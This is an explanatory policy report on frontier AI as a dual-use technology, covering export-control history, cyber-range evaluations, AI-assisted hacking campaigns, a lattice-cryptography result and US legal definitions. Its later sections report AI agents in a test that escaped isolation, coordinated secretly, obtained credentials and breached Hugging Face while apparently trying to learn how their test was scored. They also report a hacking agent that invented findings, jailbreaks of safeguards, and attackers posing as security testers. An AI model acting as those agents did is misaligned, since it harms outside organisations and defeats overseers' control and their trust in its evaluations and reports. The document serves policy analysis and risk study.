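# Dual-use risks of frontier AI: US security policy and international cooperation

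## What makes a general-purpose AI model "dual-use"?

A dual-use technology is one that serves both civilian and military ends, or that can do both good and serious harm. Since 2023, US policy has applied the term to general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry without having been built for any one of those jobs. The most capable of these models can find a flaw in a computer program and either repair it or exploit it, and a similar overlap exists in biology and chemistry. The US government has responded with tests before release, limits on exports and an effort to stay ahead of China. Much of that response borrows from older rules for aircraft, encryption software and satellites, which work better for AI in some places than in others.

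### Two meanings of the term

The older meaning comes from trade law. After the Second World War the United States split its export controls between the State Department, which licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department, which licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, known as dual-use goods. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why Commerce could not block all such goods. Armies need vehicles, clothing and copying machines too, so banning everything that might help an unfriendly military would leave little international trade. Officials therefore weigh a good's military value against its foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. The Boeing 707, for example, carried airline passengers in the 1960s while its military derivatives served as tankers and intelligence planes. The United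 States still allowed exports of the airliner, and judged such sales by how the maker had configured the product and who was buying it.

Biologists use the term differently. In the life sciences, dual-use research is work done for health or knowledge whose results someone could use to cause serious harm, with or without military involvement. A study of how a pathogen spreads may help a vaccine programme, but it could also help someone start an outbreak. Because the aim is to guard information, the decisions come at different points: whether to fund an experiment, what kind of laboratory to do it in, and how much of the result to publish.

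AI models are dual-use in both senses. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) calls AI the "quintessential" dual-use technology in the civilian-and-military sense, and points out that commercial firms pay for most of it and aim it at civilian customers. The life-sciences sense covers the fear that a chatbot might help an amateur with a pathogen. The distinction matters for policy because a licence that depends on the customer's nationality does nothing to stop a dangerous customer at home.

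### Weights, access and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The weights are the finished product, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

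Most American frontier developers keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners control. Customers send requests through an account, so the provider can monitor how they use the model, refuse a customer or withdraw the service. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the model. *Sovereign by necessity*, a preprint from the University of Surrey (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), lists several of these open-weight models from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1.

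Safeguards are more effective when a model runs on its provider's servers than when its weights are open. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is a way around them. A provider that discovers a jailbreak on its own servers can block it, but with open weights, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, a user can train the safeguards out altogether.

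Regulators want to identify which models deserve attention before anyone has used them, and the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. De Mooy (2026), in the opinion piece *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, acknowledges that compute is measurable, known to the developer in advance, and dependent on expensive hardware, but she calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Improving algorithms support her view. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations, the last federal threshold, would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later, well below the threshold. Additional training after the main run can also change what a model does while adding little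 to the total compute.

### Why a model is an awkward thing to control

An exporter knows from a machine tool's specification how precisely it cuts before selling the first one, and making another requires a factory. A pathogen is easier to copy because it reproduces, but biologists can list the strains that worry them, and a person still has to obtain a sample and keep it alive.

A model uses the same understanding of code to repair a program as to attack one, so its developer cannot simply leave out a dangerous part. The developer also does not know in advance everything the model will be able to do. It trains the model to be better at programming, then tests the finished model to learn how far the improvement extends, and outsiders sometimes discover more after release. An ordinary commercial project can therefore produce a model that the government wants to restrict. A compute threshold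 can at least give warning of this before the model exists, which a capability test cannot do.

The other difficulty is that a model's weights are a file, and copying it takes only storage and bandwidth. Running the copy can take much more hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, and will not run on a laptop. Hardware therefore still limits who can use a stolen or downloaded model and at what scale, though it doesn't limit who can have a copy.

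A tool that finds flaws in software gives the same report to an engineer at the company that maintains the software and to an attacker, and nothing in the report shows which of them requested it. The engineer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and send it to customers, who then have to install it. The attacker needs only to find someone who has not installed the repair, or to act before a repair exists.

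General-purpose AI has already been used for both cyber defence and attack. In July 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine, previously known only to attackers, in time for it to be fixed. Two months later, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and breached a small number of them. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, had used the company's coding agent and told it the work was defensive security testing. Safeguards based only on the request will struggle to catch this kind of lie, because an honest tester would ask for much the same things. Developers therefore have to assess the customer as well, which is harder and more intrusive.

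It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders have the advantage of being able to run the tool before the software ships, but they have more left to do once it finds a flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is models finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also draw on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argued in 2017 that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its skills. On that view, the answer differs among defenders, and a bank with a large security team may benefit while a hospital with old software falls further behind.

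### Three dangers that policy runs together

Most safeguards address misuse by criminals or terrorists. These people could not do the harm as well, or at all, without the model, so the quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much better someone performs a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. Refusals, account checks and well-maintained software all help reduce this danger.

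Unlike most users, a rival state already has trained specialists, and China has its own frontier developers, so a refusal from an American chatbot does little to hinder it. Washington worries instead about scale and relative advantage, which it addresses by restricting chips, protecting model weights from theft, and moving quickly.

A model can also cause harm that nobody intended by acting outside its operator's control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the phrase because it shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.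 They are right about responsibility, but the danger doesn't depend on whether the models intended anything. OpenAI did not want this outcome and did not prevent it. Export licences and rules about public release don't cover an American company's internal tests, so the remedy for this risk is to contain the models.

Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. In the campaign that Anthropic detected, a state used an ordinary commercial service, as a criminal would. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, reportedly because of a jailbreak, which is a misuse problem. Yet it imposed a licence requirement for foreign persons, a tool designed for rival states. If those reports are right, the order as written did not apply to an American criminal using the same jailbreak.

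### Three precedents

From 1949 the United States and its allies, including Japan and most of western Europe, coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. They did so because a ban works far better when the other possible sellers join in. COCOM also rested on unusual conditions. Diffie and Landau note that just after World War II the United States accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy.

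When the Cold War ended, the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM. Its 33 members included former adversaries. They agree on a common list of goods, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. The history of encryption controls shows how loosely this binds them. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the members to lift controls only on mass-market encryption below a certain strength, which implied control of everything stronger. Then evidence surfaced that an American surveillance network might be spying for commercial ends, and European governments decided that they needed strong encryption themselves. In June 2000 the European Union lifted controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners, and the United States followed within weeks.

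So a shared list lasts while its members agree on the threat. COCOM is also a poor model for controlling AI because its members could deny technology to Moscow only as the producers of that technology. Today, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. China therefore has its own models, and most US allies have no frontier model to withhold, though allies do matter for controls on chipmaking machines. COCOM also controlled machines and blueprints, which cross a border once, whereas access to a hosted model is ongoing and a government can cut it off at any time.

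Encryption controls are the precedent that opponents of AI restrictions like best. For decades the United States classed all encryption as a munition. In 1992 it agreed to quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing a key, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long to break as a 40-bit one. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but most firms did not want to build two versions of a product, according to *Encryption Technology*, a report for Congress (Nunno, 2001), so the export limit also held down security inside the United States. The threshold was soon outdated. In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to break a 40-bit key. In January 1997 one was broken in three and a half hours, though with more than one machine, so the two times aren't directly comparable. By June 1999 researchers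 at George Washington University had counted over 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. In January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped treating key length as a major test for exports.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that controls on encryption "failed". Diffie and Landau, who worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, thought the controls absurd by the 1990s but judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The two pairs are mostly describing different decades. The controls held while few people outside government wanted encryption, and collapsed once the internet gave every business a reason to want it and programmers everywhere could supply it. Demand for AI already looks like demand for encryption in the later period.

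Frontier models differ from encryption software in who can produce them. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote a strong encryption program for email, and MIT Press printed its code as a book. A frontier model currently requires a cluster of around 100,000 specialised chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski price at three to five billion dollars, and a government can find everyone who owns one. The comparison with encryption becomes close only after a developer publishes the model's weights. Publication also revives the question of whether the government can require a licence to publish source code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that it could not, and won twice. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion ahead of a rehearing that never took place, and new rules made the case moot, so the courts left the question open.

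The third precedent is GPS, which the US military built and then shared with the world. Until May 2000, the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so that only its own forces had full accuracy. Lopez reported for FlightGlobal that civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres under this practice and to 10 metres or better after it ended. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) called GPS "dual-use" and said the United States could still deny the signal region by region.

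Russia, China and Europe all have their own satellite navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that they built them simply because they could be denied access to GPS, and expect dependence on American AI to have the same effect. The dates complicate this explanation. Wilson (2017), in *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States*, a staff paper for a congressional commission, dates the start of Russia's GLONASS to 1982, thirteen years before GPS covered the globe, and finds that Chinese officers were worrying about dependence from the mid-1980s. A retired Chinese official told the South China Morning Post that his side lost track of two missiles during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis and blamed Washington (Chan, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*). That is one side's account, and Wilson dates the start of the Chinese programme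 to two years before the crisis.

Europe is the more telling case because it was an ally. In *Galileo* (1999), which proposed a European system, European Commission officials objected that safety-critical services were outside European control, that there might be charges in the future, and that European firms might lose out in a market worth €40 billion. They had asked the United States to share control of GPS, and it had refused, mainly for military reasons. Europe continued with Galileo after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, because a better signal did not address the concern about who controlled the system.

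That lesson probably applies to AI, though the remedy doesn't. The Commission expected Galileo to cost between €2.2 and €2.9 billion, and the finished constellation would locate users as well as the American one does. The cost of training a frontier model has been multiplying every year, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country that spends the money may end up with last year's model. A country can also download an open-weight model, which no government could do with satellites, but for now the leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese.

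## What harmful things can current models do?

The evidence on hacking is far better than the evidence on weapons, mainly because it is easier to collect. Researchers can build an imitation company network, tell a model to break in and count how often it succeeds. Nobody can run a similar test for a biological weapon, so researchers test models on parts of the work and disagree about what the results mean together. The evidence on loss of control comes from only a few incidents, which researchers have no good way to repeat.

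### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden item. Others are cyber ranges, imitation networks where the model must carry out dozens of linked steps, as a real intruder would.

In April 2026 UK AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed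 the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack, so the result does not show whether it could have got in by itself. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences.

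A week before Anthropic's announcement, the evidence had looked less alarming. On 30 March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated enterprise attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt, though none finished it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models did badly at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. The models were also noisy enough to be fairly easy to detect.

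By May, UK AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is somewhat better evidence that the newer version had improved.

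UK AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But the test suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so it can no longer measure how far above the trends they are.

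In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there was any jump. It argues that the latest models follow a long-standing trendline, though it accepts that they pose credible risks. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because when ability doubles every few months, a model can follow the trend exactly and still do something that no model could do a month earlier.

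UK AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted route to compromise. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

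On 1 December 2026 UK AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

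UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them. A configuration mistake also started the models further inside the network than UK AISI intended, although without login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several more qualifications: one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked the latest updates, and the network was small and entirely on the company's premises, which is now unusual.

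Other features of the test made it harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the neglected equipment that most organisations accumulate, and no human helped the models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

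The most important caveat is probably that the test had no security team. Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, and no person or AI responded to incidents. A security team would have had fifteen hours to notice the intrusion. If the Astra models are as noisy as the ones the NCSC described in March, a competent team would have a good chance of catching them, but this test could not show whether they are that noisy.

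### Attacks on real organisations

The best-described real case is still the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and calls GTG-1002. Anthropic estimates that its coding agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including reconnaissance, breaking in and sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The campaign targeted organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

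Outside analysts pointed out that the tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the new element was an agent that could use them against many targets at once. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski, who summarise these doubts, add that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound."

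Zero Energy is some evidence against that last claim, since the Astra models found their own way through a network whose designers had tried to secure it. However, the models had an unintended head start, and this happened in a simulation.

Reports of attacks involving AI have since become more common. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a Swiss news report, mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after what Engadget calls an AI-powered hack. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better phishing email to an agent that runs the whole intrusion. Without technical accounts of what the models did, these cases are evidence that attackers use AI, but they provide little evidence of how much it helps them.

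### What the developers did with their strongest models

Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

The small group with access to Claude Mythos had only a short head start. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT while Anthropic still restricted Mythos. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop misuse, but UK AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem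 prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. By late July, the open-weight Kimi K3, which people can run without going through a provider, had also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

OpenAI grades its own models under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, and in September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. The April 2025 version of the framework reserves that level for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI said it would limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

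A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about dangerous models are part of a publicity campaign by firms that need to raise enormous sums. That may be true of the announcements' tone, but UK AISI has no model to sell, and its Zero Energy result, in which the models were given only an objective, fits the second half of the definition fairly well.

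### Encryption

An intruder usually exploits a mistake in one program or network, but a weakness in encryption could affect far more systems because so many depend on the same mathematics.

Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems underlying lattice cryptography faster than earlier methods, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on this kind of cryptography, which protects data with mathematical structures in many dimensions. Governments have adopted lattice schemes because a powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and lattices were supposed to resist one. The US standards agency NIST published two such schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in 2024.

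The improvement appears only as the keys become very large. At the key sizes people use, the new method is much slower than existing attacks. Researchers who reviewed the work told NPR that the necessary quantum computer would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

Cryptographers still took the result seriously because it implies that if someone scaled up the standards in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The Cryptographic Incident Review Group, an independent panel that assessed the papers, expects further improvements soon but says it is still unknown whether any of them could reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Anthropic had disclosed in July that Mythos Preview helped find an attack on HAWK,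 another proposed scheme.

The US government responded on 2 December with two statements that seemed to conflict. In the first, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In the second, the NSA alone said that the discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat".

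Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro, for *Confused by warnings?*, that the two statements address different questions. Spies can collect encrypted messages today and wait for a way to read them, so a secret that must be kept for twenty years is at risk well before anyone can break its encryption. His reading is more plausible than an open disagreement, because the NSA signed both statements. As The Paypers notes in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the joint statement did not identify the affected systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies were referring only to Anthropic's papers.

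The official advice is for organisations to move faster to the schemes that Anthropic had just weakened in theory, which is a little awkward. An executive order in June had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Moving still makes sense, since the older schemes are the ones a realistic quantum computer would threaten. But the independent panel and the NSA also want systems in which engineers can quickly replace an algorithm if it fails. Otto (2026) describes the NSA's advisory in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

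### Biology and chemistry

The most direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial, published in February 2026, that tested whether AI models help novices in the laboratory. Among the 153 participants, 5.2 per cent of those with access to AI models completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to only four successes in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, counts that small are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. The firmer finding is that more than nine in ten participants failed whichever tool they had. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that beginners lack practical lab skill more than information.

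The trial used models from mid-2025, so it was already out of date when it appeared. UK AISI's experience with hacking is a reason not to rely on a null result that old. No model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview did in April 2026, so a test a year earlier would have recorded only failures. Progress in biology may well be slower, since a better model does not improve its user's manual skill. Finding out would require repeating the trial with current models, which takes months and a laboratory, whereas a run of Zero Energy takes less than a day.

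Studying novices is also the wrong way to assess the risk from a trained team. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Both judgements can be true only because Anthropic set the threshold higher than significant help to a capable group. For a government worried about a state weapons programme, Anthropic's admission that the model can provide such help matters more than whether it crossed the threshold.

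Anthropic also set the threshold itself and then judged whether the model had crossed it. It may have done both carefully, but the judgment would be more credible from an organization with no stake in the launch. And because the threshold covers chemical and biological weapons together, the result doesn't separate out the chemical risk, for which there is even less public evidence.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

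The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

OpenAI had been running about 1,200 of the agents in a test of hacking ability and believed they were isolated from one another. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

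Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment, not the models' intent. They point out that OpenAI had told the models to find complex paths through a computer system, and the models did so. A system with no grasp of what its operator wants will take any available route to its objective, including routes the operator would have forbidden, so the operator has to close those routes. On this view, the lesson is a fairly ordinary one that any organisation can apply to its own equipment.

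Most of that is persuasive, but METR's findings make the incident harder to attribute to poor engineering. OpenAI had not asked its agents to confer or to find out how the scoring worked, so they were cooperating to pursue something other than what OpenAI intended. Containment also gets harder as models improve. The agents' way out relied partly on a flaw that nobody had known about, and the better models are at finding such flaws, the less engineers can rely on having closed every route.

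UK AISI also had a containment problem with Zero Energy, where a fault in the test environment let the models start too far inside the network. UK AISI had disabled internet access for every run, so the error spoiled part of an experiment but affected nobody outside it. Disabling access takes little effort, but developers cannot do it in every test because many useful agents need the internet.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

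A typical run costs $168, so the price of using the model is no longer much of an obstacle for attackers or defenders. A company could run a similar tool on its own network to learn what an intruder would find. Defenders then have extra work to do, and the evidence that AI can speed up that work is mixed.

AI can now fix software flaws as well as find them. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems found, exploited and patched flaws in real open-source projects. It ended in August 2025, before any of the models in UK AISI's recent tests existed. Google has built a tool called CodeMender for the same purpose, and told a House committee, in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2026), that such tools had shown "immense potential". Google is describing its own product, but the competition is reasonable evidence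 that software makers can automate much of this work.

Installing the repairs is harder to automate. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any old system they cannot scan, patch or monitor. A cloud company may manage that, but a town council whose payments run on a fifteen-year-old program can't switch it off and may not have anyone on duty to install an update the same afternoon. Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new, which means many organisations had already failed to follow it when attackers were slower.

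Researchers call such bodies trailing-edge organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to countries as well, because price, lack of computing power or another state's export decision may keep a government's defenders from using the best models, as happened briefly in June 2026. Attackers face fewer limits because they need only one capable model, which they can rent, jailbreak or download.

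Surveys of companies are more positive. IBM's annual study of data breaches found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved more than two million dollars per incident on average, and firms that monitor networks for clients say AI has cut investigations from hours to minutes. But IBM and the monitoring firms sell these services. The organisations that buy the most AI also tend to have larger security budgets and better staff, which may explain as much of the savings as the software does.

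Government agencies mostly expect AI to favour defenders eventually. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, which the NSA published, that AI will improve defence "over time" but is already speeding up threats. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that AI will strengthen defence only if governments, companies and non-profits act quickly to spread the tools widely and safely.

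The optimistic case is weakest on that condition. The long-run argument is sound enough, because a flaw that a developer removes before release never reaches customers, and automated tools should remove a great many. But programs already in use will be around for years, and people with little training are now adding more flawed software by having AI write code they cannot check. The need for skilled labour used to limit how many attacks a group could attempt, and cheap agents are removing that limit sooner than most organisations can hire staff and test and replace their software. Over the next few years, the defenders most likely to benefit are the large software and cloud companies. Organisations that run old systems with small staffs will probably be worse off, unless somebody else pays for and does much of the repair work.

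## How do governments define the danger?

A legal definition determines which models officials may ask about and which harms they look for. The American definition has changed a great deal since 2023. Joe Biden's administration named three kinds of harm and published the numerical threshold that triggered a duty to report. Donald Trump's main order on frontier models covers only one kind, hacking, and keeps the threshold secret. Britain, the European Union and China each define the danger differently, so a model that one government treats as dangerous can be an ordinary product under another's rules.

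### The order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created the legal category "dual-use foundation model". A model belonged to it if it had all of these features:

- training on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting missing parts of its data and nobody has to label the data first;
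- at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights;
- usefulness across a wide range of contexts;
- a high level of performance, either already or after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets, or evade human control through deception or obfuscation. The order introduced these examples with "such as", so other harms could also count. A model qualified even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse every dangerous request. This was sensible because people often find jailbreaks.

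The examples are narrower than they look. The weapons example concerns non-experts, so it would not cover the significant help that Anthropic says Mythos 5 could give well-resourced groups without safeguards, although the general phrase about serious risks to security probably does. The control example requires deception or obfuscation, so it might not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A model that takes a route its operator forgot to close has not necessarily deceived anyone.

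The definition's minimum size, tens of billions of parameters, is an odd requirement. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly, without a minimum size, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. Size is also a weak guide to capability, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), and the small model will often keep much of the large one's ability.

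Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, Biden's reporting rules relied on training compute. Companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical peak, or about a month at 40 per cent of that peak. The cluster rule therefore helped the government locate machines that could train a reportable model in a reasonable time.

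The compute threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower because these models are usually much smaller. They are also specialised, so a model trained only on DNA arguably fails the definition's tests of broad data and wide usefulness. In practice, who had to report depended on the compute thresholds, and the long definition mattered less than it appeared to.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance, those results had to cover helping non-state groups with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. So companies had to report on some dangers that the definition did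 not name.

Biden did not require a licence, and his reporting rules did not let officials stop a release. He based the rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Opponents objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies in an emergency, not to supervise software research. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office.

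### From safety to security

A year after the order, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, introduced a second term, "frontier AI model." It defined this as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. The definition has no compute threshold, and the standard for qualifying rises as the best models improve.

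Biden asked the US AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release, if the developers agreed. The testers were to check whether the models could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The Energy Department took responsibility for nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA for classified cyber tests.

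NSM-25 also distinguished between AI safety and AI security. It used "safety" to mean limiting harm from misuse, accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack and theft.

Trump revoked EO 14110 through EO 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NSM-25 formally remained in force, although it took its basic definitions from the revoked order, until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House dismissed NSM-25 as outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

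The Trump administration kept most of the dangers on Biden's list. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include autonomous behaviour, which had been on Biden's list.

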